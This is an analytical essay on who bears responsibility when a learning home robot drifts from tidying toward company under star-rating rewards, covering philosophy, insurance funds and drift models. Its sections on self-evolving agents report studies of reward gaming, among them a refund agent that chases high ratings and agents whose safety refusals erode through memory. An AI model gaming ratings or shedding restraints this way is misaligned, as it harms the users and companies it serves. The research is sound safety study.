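They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, until their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. Beth's values are compelled, meaning she cannot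 get rid of them by her own efforts and did not arrange to have them.

Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's basic motivation is compelled in this sense, even if the robot learns and surprises its designers. A robot needs some objective before it can do anything, including learn. If it learns from reward, engineers choose the reward, and the robot cannot give it up.

On this account, the tidying robot did not choose its acquired goal. The household can change the goal by rating the floor, but the robot cannot change it by concluding that star ratings are a poor guide to what the household needs, because its learning uses star ratings as the measure of success. The same objection would apply to a goal generated by the robot's own software if engineers had written the rule by which the software selects goals. Whether such a goal could count as the robot's own in some weaker sense is a separate question.

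The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their basic motivations. The resident did not choose to want company, and she probably could not stop wanting it by choice. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside forces undermine responsibility only when they shape an agent in certain ways, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than growing up. However, they also say that compulsion need not come from another agent. If so, evolution could compel people too, and the argument might excuse everybody. A better distinction may be that the resident can weigh her wish for company against other things she cares about, and can sometimes act against it, while the tidying robot has one score and nothing to weigh it against. Few households would want to lease a robot that could question its own reward, but such a robot would be a more serious candidate for blame.

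*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) extends the argument to pairs of humans and robots and considers whether they could form a single collective agent that bears responsibility. Calling the resident and the robot one agent because they have spent thirty weeks shaping each other would make her share responsibility for her own fall, even though she did not know what effect her ratings were having.

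Gogoshin sets a lower standard in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*. She finds that much of how people actually hold one another responsible serves to regulate behaviour. On her view, a robot that reliably follows moral rules could have enough agency to belong to the moral community. The tidying robot would not qualify yet, because it follows ratings and has no rule about hazards. It might come closer if the manufacturer taught it always to clear away anything people could trip over. Even then, a relative might reasonably feel that blaming the robot achieved no more than reporting the fault.

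This is harder to see when the robot can talk. If asked about the bag, the tidying robot could probably apologize gracefully, and the apology might even earn a five-star rating. But the apology is only more conversation if it doesn't change what the robot does the next afternoon.

### Whom people blame

People may blame a robot even if philosophers think they should not. In *On the influence of symbols and myths in the responsibility ascription problem*, Mudry, Degallier and Billard cite research showing that people see more autonomous robots as more human and therefore more responsible. They give no sample size or effect size, so it is unclear how strong this tendency is.

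Mudry and fellow roboticists think people are biased towards holding robots responsible. When a dog hurts somebody, people may have it put down, but they hardly ever ask whether it was morally responsible. They ask about the owner, even though a dog is a far more complex autonomous agent than the robots Mudry and colleagues had in mind. The roboticists think people treat robots differently because engineers build them to imitate human beings and because there is a long history of stories about artificial people. They mention ancient statues that priests questioned and then secretly operated to produce an answer. They hold the maker responsible for the possibilities a robot offers and the user responsible for what he does with them.

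The finding about autonomy does not show how people would judge the tidying robot, because a robot can be highly autonomous without having learned anything since it left the factory. A more useful experiment would describe the same fall to every participant and vary only how the robot came to neglect the hallway. Some would read that engineers had programmed it to put conversation first, others that it had learned this from the resident's ratings, and others that its software had proposed the goal. Participants would also rate the blame of the robot, the manufacturer and the user separately. If they had to divide 100 points among the three, every point given to the robot would leave one less for the manufacturer and the user, even if participants thought the manufacturer was no less to blame.

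Experiments of this kind can help predict whether a jury would be more lenient toward a manufacturer that advertised its robot as having a mind of its own, or whether the resident's family would accept money from a fund if nobody apologised. They cannot show that the robot ought to answer. If people blamed the robot because it had a face, that would be a reason to warn jurors that a face can affect their judgment. Evidence about what people know is more directly relevant to who should answer. If most users who saw the star panel did not know that it changed the robot's priorities, that would support excusing the resident.

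### Who pays in and what triggers payment

A common fund avoids these questions by paying the victim first. The European Parliament compared the idea to car insurance. Producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, and a fund would cover damage that no policy covered. Parliament noted that motor insurance covers what people do wrong, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. For the tidying robot, this means the manufacturer, the supplier of the AI model, the leasing company and perhaps the household.

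Parliament left open whether there should be one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or regularly over its lifetime. It also suggested giving each robot a number in a public register, so that anyone who dealt with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and any limits on compensation for property damage.

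Regular payments suit learning robots better than a one-off fee, which has to reflect the robot's risk as it leaves the factory. The tidying robot was safest at that point. A yearly fee could rise as the robot spent fewer hours tidying, which would also give the leasing company a reason to check those hours.

Deciding what should trigger payment is harder. Ordinary liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally liable, so it ensures there is money for valid claims but does not help a resident who has no valid claim against anyone. A no-fault fund could pay whenever a robot causes an injury, but this robot only failed to pick up a bag. If the fund covered such failures, it would have to decide which bags a robot should have picked up, which would revive much of the dispute about defects and reasonable care. If it paid for every fall in a home with a robot, it would become general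 accident insurance, and robot owners would be paying for falls that had nothing to do with robots.

### What happens to the incentive to prevent falls

A fund can also make safety less profitable. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's robots cause ten falls a year, at a cost of €4 per robot. A rule that makes the robot clear the hallway first would cost €2 per robot each year and prevent eight of those falls. If the manufacturer pays for its own robots' falls, the rule cuts its total cost from €4 to €2.80 per robot, which gives it good reason to add the rule.

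Suppose two such manufacturers pay for all falls through an equal levy on every robot. If neither adds the rule, each pays €4 per robot. If only one does, the levy drops to €2.40, but the careful manufacturer also pays €2 for the rule. Its total is €4.40, which is €0.40 more than before, while its careless competitor saves €1.60. With more manufacturers in the fund, the careful one would recover even less of what it spent.

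The fund can correct this by charging more for robots that cause more falls, or by compensating the resident at once and then recovering the money from the manufacturer if its design was at fault. Parliament also considered limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund, which could make the problem worse. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament insisted that, except for property damage, victims should not receive less merely because a robot caused the harm. The resident could therefore still expect full compensation for her wrist, but if the manufacturer's share were capped, the other contributors would have to cover the rest.

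### Insurance on sale in China

Insurers already sell commercial cover for humanoid robots, but it is much narrower than what Parliament had in mind. In January 2026 the Chinese insurer Ping An launched a policy for leased robots, the country's first according to Asia Insurance Review's *Ping An P&C launches the first insurance policy* (2026). (Re)in Asia's *Ping An pilots ‘insurance + leasing’ cover for embodied robots in China* (2026) reports that the policy combines cover for the hardware with cover for liability to third parties, product quality and leaks of information. Another insurer, CPIC, had introduced a product in October 2025 that covers humanoids in commercial use from production and sale to leasing and use, according to (Re)in Asia. Yicai's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* describes these products as a response to accident and liability risks holding back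 large-scale use of humanoids.

A third insurer, PICC, offers such cover in two parts. The company explains in EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) that one part pays for damage to the robot itself, from causes such as fire, falls, electrical failures, cyberattacks and "abnormal operations", and the other pays for injuries and property damage that the robot causes to third parties while operating. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, adds that PICC covers system crashes caused by faulty algorithms, and that its Suzhou branch has issued a liability policy for delivery robots worth up to one million yuan.

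The cover for the robot itself would probably not apply to the tidying robot, which has not crashed and has no broken parts. The liability cover might pay for the resident's wrist injury if the leasing company held the policy and she counted as a third party, but the insurer could still argue that the bag, not the robot, caused the fall. Neither kind of cover would compensate the household for an untidy flat. A policy for learning robots would have to specify whether a lasting change in the robot's behaviour counts as a fault, and from what date.

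Insurers could encourage precautions by charging less for robots that always clear the hallway first, but this requires data on how each robot behaves. A critic quoted by zhangxinyue complains that premiums do not yet adequately reflect how often a robot is used, let alone what it has learned. Insurers have a similar difficulty with AI software. Lewin-Smith of Testudo, a start-up that insures against harm from generative AI, told S&P Global that traditional underwriters were paying claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

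Another drawback of paying without fault is that the resident gets her money without anyone having to reconstruct thirty weeks of updates to learn what happened. A fund that tries to recover its money from the manufacturer would have a reason to investigate, and it would have evidence to examine if robots carried the "black box" recorder that Parliament recommended for advanced robots. In the harmless ending there is no payout to recover, so a fund would have no financial reason to find out why the robot stopped tidying.

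## Does the manufacturer's design cause the change? How learning after deployment works

To find out why the robot stopped tidying, an investigator would first have to know which part of it had changed. Nguyen and colleagues divide a deployed robot into five parts: the policy, the memory, the perception software, the workflow and the body model. The perception software turns camera images and other signals into a description of the surroundings. The workflow breaks a job into steps, and the body model keeps track of the robot's joints, motors and sensors.

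All five parts can change on the slow loop of hours to months. In slightly adapted notation, each update is

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *L*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)

where *s* is the state of the five parts after *t* updates, *x* is the experience the robot has gathered in use, *L* is the learning procedure and *θ* stands for that procedure's settings.

The formula helps to separate the household's contribution from the manufacturer's. The household supplies much of *x*, through its ratings and by living around the robot. The manufacturer writes *L*, chooses *θ* and delivers the robot in its first state. Nguyen and colleagues also allow the settings to change, on a still slower loop, so that a robot could alter how it learns, but the manufacturer would have written the rule for that too.

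### What changes in each part

Much recent work retrains the policy on what robots do in use, and *HELP* (2026) describes this trend as accelerating over the past year. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), sixteen two-armed robots start with a policy trained on data that people collected. As they attempt tasks, they send a shared store each attempt, any human corrections and a label for success or failure. The learning procedure estimates which actions tend to lead to success and shifts the policy towards them. With four hours per method, or about 60 hours of robot time, this policy scored 0.95 across eight real tasks, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. A policy that had only learned to copy examples scored 0.76.

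*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies a similar idea to 96 robots, which improve a shared policy without new demonstrations or corrections from experts. Robots may run different versions of the policy while learning continues, so an investigator would also need to know which version each robot was running on a given day.

A robot can also learn by storing experience. Nguyen and colleagues describe LEGION, a system for robot arms that sorts tasks into groups and opens a new group when a task fits none of the existing ones, which keeps new learning from overwriting old learning. It learned ten tasks one after another, with an average success rate of 0.84 and an average forgetting score of zero. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the policy's weights fixed, but its robot improves during use because the policy takes in a running history of observations, actions and rewards. A manufacturer's promise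 to keep the weights fixed therefore does not guarantee that the robot's behaviour will stay the same.

The workflow can change as well. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes robots that use a general AI model as a planner. The planner learns when to call the policy, how to instruct it and when to use a scripted skill instead. Because the planner can learn to avoid the policy's failures but not fix them, the proposed system, ROBO-COP, updates both the planner and the policy. It retrains the policy on the robot's own executions when this could fix a recurring failure. On three real tasks, success in situations that the robot had not trained on rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

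A planner that learns to avoid tasks that have failed could change what a robot does all day, even without star ratings. If the tidying robot kept dropping heavy bags, its planner might learn to leave them alone and choose a task at which it succeeds more often, such as conversation. The household would see the same neglected hallway, but changing the ratings panel would not fix it.

Engineers can also let a language model write the reward. A system called Eureka gives the model a simulator's source code and prompts it to write reward functions, which are short programs that score the robot's behaviour. Eureka trains a simulated robot with each one and uses the results to revise the code. Across 29 simulated environments and ten robot bodies, these rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Engineers can read the reward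 code and compare versions, but the reward can still be a poor proxy for the behaviour they want. Another system in the survey turns a model's explanation of a failure into a reward for a real robot. Its designers also kept a way of learning from actual successes because the policy could exploit the generated reward.

A robot may also leave a flat untidy because of problems with its perception or its model of its own body. In one study of pretrained vision models across 17 tasks, no model was best at everything, and the researchers' own model matched or beat the best reported results only after they had adapted it to the task or setting. Another group used a single camera to teach a legged robot a model of its own movement. The robot could detect damage and adjust by comparing the model's predictions with what the camera recorded. A tidying robot may do less tidying because it no longer recognises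 bags, or because a worn joint makes it misjudge its reach. Nguyen and colleagues note that wear and sensor drift may first show up as poor performance on a task. An investigator should rule out these causes before concluding that the robot has learned a new goal.

The parts also affect one another. A new sensor changes what the robot can perceive, for example, and that may require a new policy.

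In most of these experiments, people set the task in advance, but a star rating applies to whatever the robot is doing when somebody taps the panel.

### How a proxy reward takes over the day

Suppose the tidying robot divides its day between tidying and keeping the household company. The household's ratings average three stars out of five for tidying and four for company. Dividing by five gives scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The robot leaves the factory spending 95% of its time on tidying and 5% on company. Each week, the learning procedure multiplies each activity's share of time by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that activity's score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

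In the first week, this means multiplying 95 by about 1.82 and 5 by about 2.23, which gives 173.1 and 11.1. After rescaling, the shares are 94% and 6%. The ratio of company to tidying grows by a factor of *e*^0.2, or about 1.22, every week. After *t* weeks, the share of company is therefore

1 / (1 + 19*e*^(−0.2*t*))

where 19 is the starting ratio of 95 to 5. The two shares are equal when *e*^(0.2*t*) reaches 19, after about 14.7 weeks.

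| Week | Tidying | Company | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0.66 |
| 15 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 0.75 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 88.7% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.79 |

Nobody chose this outcome. The learning procedure contains no instruction to keep anyone company, and the household only showed that it liked company somewhat better than tidying. Yet the outcome follows predictably from the reward, which never changed from the first week to the thirtieth, when the robot was still collecting stars.

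The drift is easy to miss because it is gradual. The share of time the robot spends tidying falls by about one percentage point in the first week and by about five points a week around the middle of the drift. Someone who checked in the fifth week would find the robot still tidying seven-eighths of the time.

The average score rises throughout, so a manufacturer that watched only its ratings would think the product was improving while its designed function disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a broader objective, which subtracts two penalties from task performance, one for changing faster than anyone can verify and one for losing competence the robot already had. Even the penalty for lost competence might miss this case, because the robot seldom tidies but may still be able to whenever somebody tests it.

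The outcome depends on both the scores and the starting shares. If the scores differed by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the two activities would take equal time after about 29 weeks. If company had started at 1% of the day, they would take equal time after 23 weeks. Either change would delay the takeover but not prevent it. If company had started at zero, it would have stayed there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the household had rated company at 0.5, below tidying, its share would have shrunk to less than 0.3% by the thirtieth week.

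The example is simpler than any real robot. A neural network does not store a percentage for each of two activities, real ratings are patchy, and the scores would probably not stay constant, since people may value tidying more once the flat is a mess. Suppose the score for tidying is 0.6 when the robot tidies all day, and rises by 0.03 for every ten percentage points of the day that move to company. The two scores are then equal when company takes two-thirds of the day, and the robot settles there. It would still spend most of its day on company, though less than 95%.

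The same pressure exists in more complicated systems. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a system proposes updates to itself, scores them on a proxy for usefulness and keeps the best. If the selection leaves out important constraints, the system can keep updates that are unsafe in other situations. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism of drift and does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. In the flat, too, the robot could keep the resident company and clear the hallway if the reward gave it reason to do both.

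### What happened to software agents

The best-known experiments on unintended change concern software agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for a harmful or unintended change that an agent causes by updating itself. They looked for it in the model's weights, the agent's memory, the tools it makes or adopts, and its workflow.

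In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and saved strategies based on its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It had refused 99.4% of such requests before it had any memories, but it refused only 54.4% when given these strategies, even though the underlying model's weights had not changed. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.

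This agent had lost a restraint, not acquired a goal. A customer service agent in the same study is much more like the tidying robot. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversations with customers and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. According to the logs, it had recently granted a customer's unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. In the study's illustration, such an agent offers refunds to customers who never asked for one.

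To test this more systematically, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action that had received good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Without the histories, none of the models made an unsafe choice.

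The refund agent changed abruptly, whereas the robot in the worked example changed gradually. Shao and colleagues also found that a language model's safety scores declined gradually over 200 steps as it retrained its own weights on problems it had generated. The speed of a change might therefore help an investigator find its cause. If the tidying robot's hours shifted a little every week, retraining is the more likely cause. If it abandoned the hallway from one week to the next, the investigator should look for a new entry in its memory, perhaps from one especially well-rated afternoon. This is only a rough guide, since the refund result comes from one model in one scenario.

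The researchers found that telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe choices in the rating cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A manufacturer could easily add such an instruction, but relying on it would be unwise.

The researchers wrote the misleading histories by hand, so the 40 cases show how agents respond to such histories but not how often they arise. None of the agents was a robot. A refund agent can repeat its behavior as fast as customers write in, while a robot that spends an afternoon with a resident gets perhaps a few ratings.

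### Replications in 2026

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) also object, in *SEABench*, that the misevolution study compares agents before and after they update themselves but does not establish that the updates, rather than chance, caused particular failures. Their experiment pairs each agent that can update itself with an otherwise identical agent that cannot. Both work as personal assistants for a fictional user with emails, calendars, and financial and medical records. The self-updating agent first completes ordinary tasks, during which it may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off its updating and test both agents on later tasks that they could complete safely.

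The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but never on whether they had done so safely, so they were learning from a proxy reward much like the stars. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

Self-updating agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their fixed partners. They also failed the safety test in 43.9% of 720 cases, while the fixed agents never failed it. The safety results exaggerate the difference because the researchers had searched for cases in which the self-updating agent failed and its partner did not. A fairer comparison covers all the candidate tasks they tried during that search, where self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and fixed agents failed 833 (24%). Because these tasks also came from a search for failures, neither rate shows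 how often an ordinary assistant would fail. But the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that updating made failures more likely.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a home robot. Its agents plan household tasks in simulation. Each agent first stored experience from harmless tasks only, and the researchers then gave it harmful instructions that it should have refused. All seven language models complied more often after storing experience. The compliance rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

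The content of the stored experience seems to matter, beyond any distraction caused by a longer prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the experience with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where memory grew during use, DeepSeek's rate rose from 24.5% to 32.3% with the experience but stayed at 24.5% with the extra instructions. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 27.9% with the experience and to 23.4% with the extra instructions. The researchers think agents learn from completed tasks how to proceed but not when to hold back.

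Part of the increase came from better formatting. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and attributed between 18% and 39% of them, depending on the model, mainly to this cause. In these cases, the agent was no less cautious than before, but it had learned from its memories to write commands in a form the simulator accepted, so it could now carry out instructions it had previously bungled.

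It is unclear whether these changes keep growing. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent which loses 1% of its safety compliance with each update would lose about 40% after 50 updates (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that every update does the same proportional damage. In the household simulation, compliance with harmful instructions rose early and then levelled off, although Zhao and colleagues report a further decline in safety in runs of more than 800 steps.

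The evidence on physical robots does not cover the running case. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that systems which modify themselves may gain capabilities beyond their original design, and cites robots that taught themselves new ways to handle objects. But that is a gain in skill, and the fleet experiments measured success at set tasks, not how the robots divided their day.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by placing pairs of identical robots in similar homes, letting one of each pair learn from ratings while the other stayed fixed, and recording how many hours each spent on every activity. If only the learning robots changed how they spent their time, learning would be the likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth source of misevolution that software agents lack, a body that changes while the robot's model of it does not. The fixed robots would help control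 for this too, because their joints would wear at much the same rate.

### The manufacturer's share of the cause

In the worked example, if the design had reserved 70% of the day for tidying, company could never have taken more than 30%, even with the same ratings. The robot would have kept tidying under the original design if the household had given company two and a half stars. The drift needed both the learning procedure and the ratings, so neither the manufacturer nor the household can call the other the only cause.

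The household rated company only one star higher than tidying, but the learning procedure gave company almost the whole day. As long as the scores stay constant, the procedure eventually gives nearly all the time to whichever activity scores higher, however small the difference. A resident who gives tidying three stars and company four is not asking for a 95 to 5 split in favour of company. She might have been happiest with an hour of conversation and a clear hallway. The manufacturer chose a procedure that could not accommodate that preference, and the household could not correct it from the panel.

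This also weakens the comparison with a thousand identical robots, of which only one drifted. The other 999 have the same tendency but have not shown it, because their households rate tidying higher or perhaps because nobody has used the panel much. Similarly, the engineers who designed a bridge that would collapse under any lorry above a certain weight are responsible for that weakness even on days when no such lorry crosses it.

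The manufacturer's share is smaller if the resident asked for company outright or the household installed other software. The supplier of the general AI model may also have contributed, since in the household simulation, stored experience raised compliance with harmful instructions by 3.3 percentage points in the least affected model and 11.9 in the most affected. But the manufacturer chose which model to buy and could have compared several first. If a model wrote the reward, as in Eureka, the manufacturer chose the process that produced the proxy rather than the proxy itself, and it could have read the code.

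Responsibility is harder to assign when the change comes from a single memorable episode. Nobody at the manufacturer could have known that this resident would give five stars on a particular afternoon. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which includes follow-up tests of misevolution, describes a mechanism that designers included deliberately, in which agents save highly rated episodes and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. A company that builds its robot this way has decided that one highly rated episode may shape the robot's later behavior many times, even if the company cannot predict which episode it will be.

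Even if the manufacturer's design caused much of the change, that does not settle who deserves blame. None of these studies followed a robot through thirty weeks in somebody's flat, so the case against the manufacturer still rests on a simple model and on experiments with software. The manufacturer could answer it with its own records. If they show that the robot stopped clearing the hallway because it kept dropping bags, or because a joint had worn, the stars did not cause the change. The company would then have to explain the planner or the joint.

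## Do users cause the change? How adaptive interfaces and people shape each other

The manufacturer's records would also show that the household gave hundreds of stars for conversation and very few for the hallway. These ratings strongly suggest that the household caused the change, but the robot also influenced the ratings it learns from. People can only rate what a robot does in front of them, and after some weeks of its company they may want different things from it.

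### How an interface learns from its own offers

Suppose the tidying robot asks before it starts anything. Its adaptive interface repeats four steps all day:

1. It offers an activity, such as sitting with the resident or clearing the hallway.
2. It records whether she accepts.
3. It updates its estimate of how much she likes that activity.
4. It uses the new estimate to choose what to offer next.

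These steps form a loop. If the robot offers company more often, it collects more acceptances of company, its estimate rises, and it offers company more often still. An activity it rarely offers cannot catch up, however much she would enjoy the result. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues classify one method that learns people's preferences as changing the robot's objective, whereas most other methods change its skills or memory. They also classify it as active, meaning the robot starts the update itself.

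*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes mathematically how a system's offers affect users' choices. In its simulation of a content recommender, a user's chance of choosing an item is proportional to the item's share of the list times a factor that grows with how much the user likes it. If the robot offers company nine times as often as tidying and the resident likes both equally, 90% of her choices will be company. If she likes tidying enough to double its factor, company will still make up 82% of her choices (9/11).

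A designer can correct for this by measuring the share of offers accepted instead of the total. If a resident accepts all 90 offers of company and all ten offers of tidying, the totals are 90 to ten, but the acceptance rates are equal and show no preference. The manufacturer decides whether the robot learns from the totals or the rates, and the resident sees neither.

### Identical robots with different occupations

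The Pólya urn, a model named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how far such a loop can go even when the resident has no preference. The robot keeps a count for each of two activities, starting at one, and offers each activity with a probability proportional to its count. The resident is indifferent and accepts every offer, and each acceptance adds one to that activity's count.

The first offer is equally likely to be company or tidying. If it is company, the counts become two to one, and the next offer is company with probability 2/3. The chance that both offers are company is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are tidying is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

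The same pattern holds for any number of offers. After *n* offers, each particular order that contains *k* offers of company has the probability

*k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. There are *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is, so every possible total is equally likely. In the long run, each robot's share of company settles down, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

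If a manufacturer put one of these robots in each of a thousand identical homes, about 250 would end up spending more than three-quarters of their time on company, and about 250 would spend less than a quarter. The first few offers matter most. One robot in five begins with four offers of company in a row, and 97% of those robots go on to spend most of their time on company.

This further weakens the comparison with a thousand identical robots. In the urn model, the robots come to differ even though the homes are identical. The residents only accept what the robots offer. The differences arise by chance, and the manufacturer's rule for choosing offers makes them permanent.

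The manufacturer can work out the distribution of outcomes across its robots before it sells any, even though it cannot predict what any one robot will do. Even if Matthias was right that such statistics do not settle who is responsible for one machine, they show what the manufacturer could have known when it chose the design. A company that expects a quarter of its tidying robots to give up most of their tidying cannot reasonably claim that this outcome was unforeseen.

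It can also easily narrow the spread. If the counts start at 19 for tidying and one for company, robots would spend an average of 5% of their time on company in the long run. About 1.4% would spend more than a fifth of their time on it, and about one in 524,000 would spend more than half.

Real residents have preferences, but a weak preference may take years to overcome early luck. If both counts again start at one, and the resident always accepts company but turns down one offer of tidying in ten, nearly all the robot's offers will eventually be of company. At 20 offers a day, however, roughly 30% of such robots would still be doing more tidying than talking after thirty weeks. Someone reading a household's records could therefore infer the opposite of what it prefers. In the earlier worked example with the proxy reward, by contrast, the household's ratings gave the drift a direction from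 the start.

### Systems that change what people want

A real resident might change, unlike the one in the urn. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that alter the data they later learn from. If engineers score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave. Both could happen in the flat. The resident may come to enjoy conversation more, and a relative who wants a clear hallway may give up on the panel and stop rating.

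Designers often try to avoid this by making a system short-sighted, so that it learns only from immediate results. Krueger and colleagues used a simple repeated game to test whether that works. In each round, a program can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating but loses it a full point in the next round, so a short-sighted program should defect. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to change the situation to its later advantage, which the designers wanted to rule out.

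Ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. One common learning method sometimes led to cooperation without the outer loop, and in three of five runs its learners kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

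The outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests moved faster and further, and after a few hundred steps the service typically had only one type of user left. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the results show only that the outer loop can speed them up. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate.

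A manufacturer could create such an outer loop by accident if it copied the software of its best-rated robots onto its worst-rated ones every month. It would probably think of this as quality control, but the best-rated robots would include those whose residents had become easy to please and those whose critics had stopped rating them. In their simple game, Krueger and colleagues remedied the problem by repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This did not work well in the news service.

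Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders with recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with what the recommender shows them. The researchers measured engagement, then judged the same choices by the users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

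| Recommender | Engagement | Value by first preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users had gained nothing when judged by their original preferences. A company that looked only at engagement would have picked it. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%, more than the "slight" loss Carroll and colleagues describe, although this left engagement only 8% below the short-sighted system's.

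Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences, and their simulated users follow an economic model that real people may not. We therefore cannot use their numbers to estimate how much a home robot would change people. Their method is more useful here. They trained a model of users on records from earlier recommenders, and it ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, as the users' true simulated preferences did. If this worked with real people, a manufacturer could use records from its earlier robots to estimate how a new interface would change its customers before releasing it. It would then be harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the change.

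### Whether her new preference counts

By the thirtieth week, the resident may sincerely say that she would rather have company than a clear hallway. If the robot's offers helped produce that preference, it is unclear how much her approval proves.

Comparing with random recommendations is better than going by what the resident wanted in the first week, because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. She may have wanted more company because winter came and fewer friends visited. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude standard, because people change their minds all the time, and nobody should want a system that works to keep their preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues make the similar point that a designer can remove a system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to stop them from changing, for example after they hear a good argument.

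A leasing company could have some robots choose their offers at random and compare the residents who use them with similar people whose robots adapt. If both groups came to want more company, the adaptive offers would probably not be the reason. The comparison would not show how the residents would have felt without a robot, because random offers still include company.

The robot should still follow her preference now, because it is her home and people acquire many good preferences from those around them. But the manufacturer cannot use her approval as proof that its design was sound, because the design may have produced that approval. Her approval also doesn't settle the matter for anyone else who lives there and has to step over the bags.

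A system can also collect better ratings without changing anybody's tastes. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues tested did so, since customers had presumably always liked refunds. Krueger and colleagues warn that any system trained on human feedback could instead improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. To tell the two apart, an investigator could look at the resident's ratings for conversation. If the resident had always liked conversation, those ratings would be high from the beginning, and only the robot's behaviour would change. If the robot had made the resident easier to satisfy, the ratings would rise over the weeks even though the conversation was no better.

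People also change how they teach. In a system called HIL-SERL, a person corrects robot arms as they learn. The arms reached a 100% success rate within one to two and a half hours, and by the end the person no longer had to intervene. Without corrections, the success rate was 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. The researchers measured success separately, so they could tell that the lack of corrections went with good performance. In the flat, the resident may stop correcting the robot because it tidies well, because she has got used to the mess, or because correcting it never seemed to help. An interface that treats silence as approval would learn the same thing in all three cases.

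### Tay and the users who attacked it

Some users change a system on purpose. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

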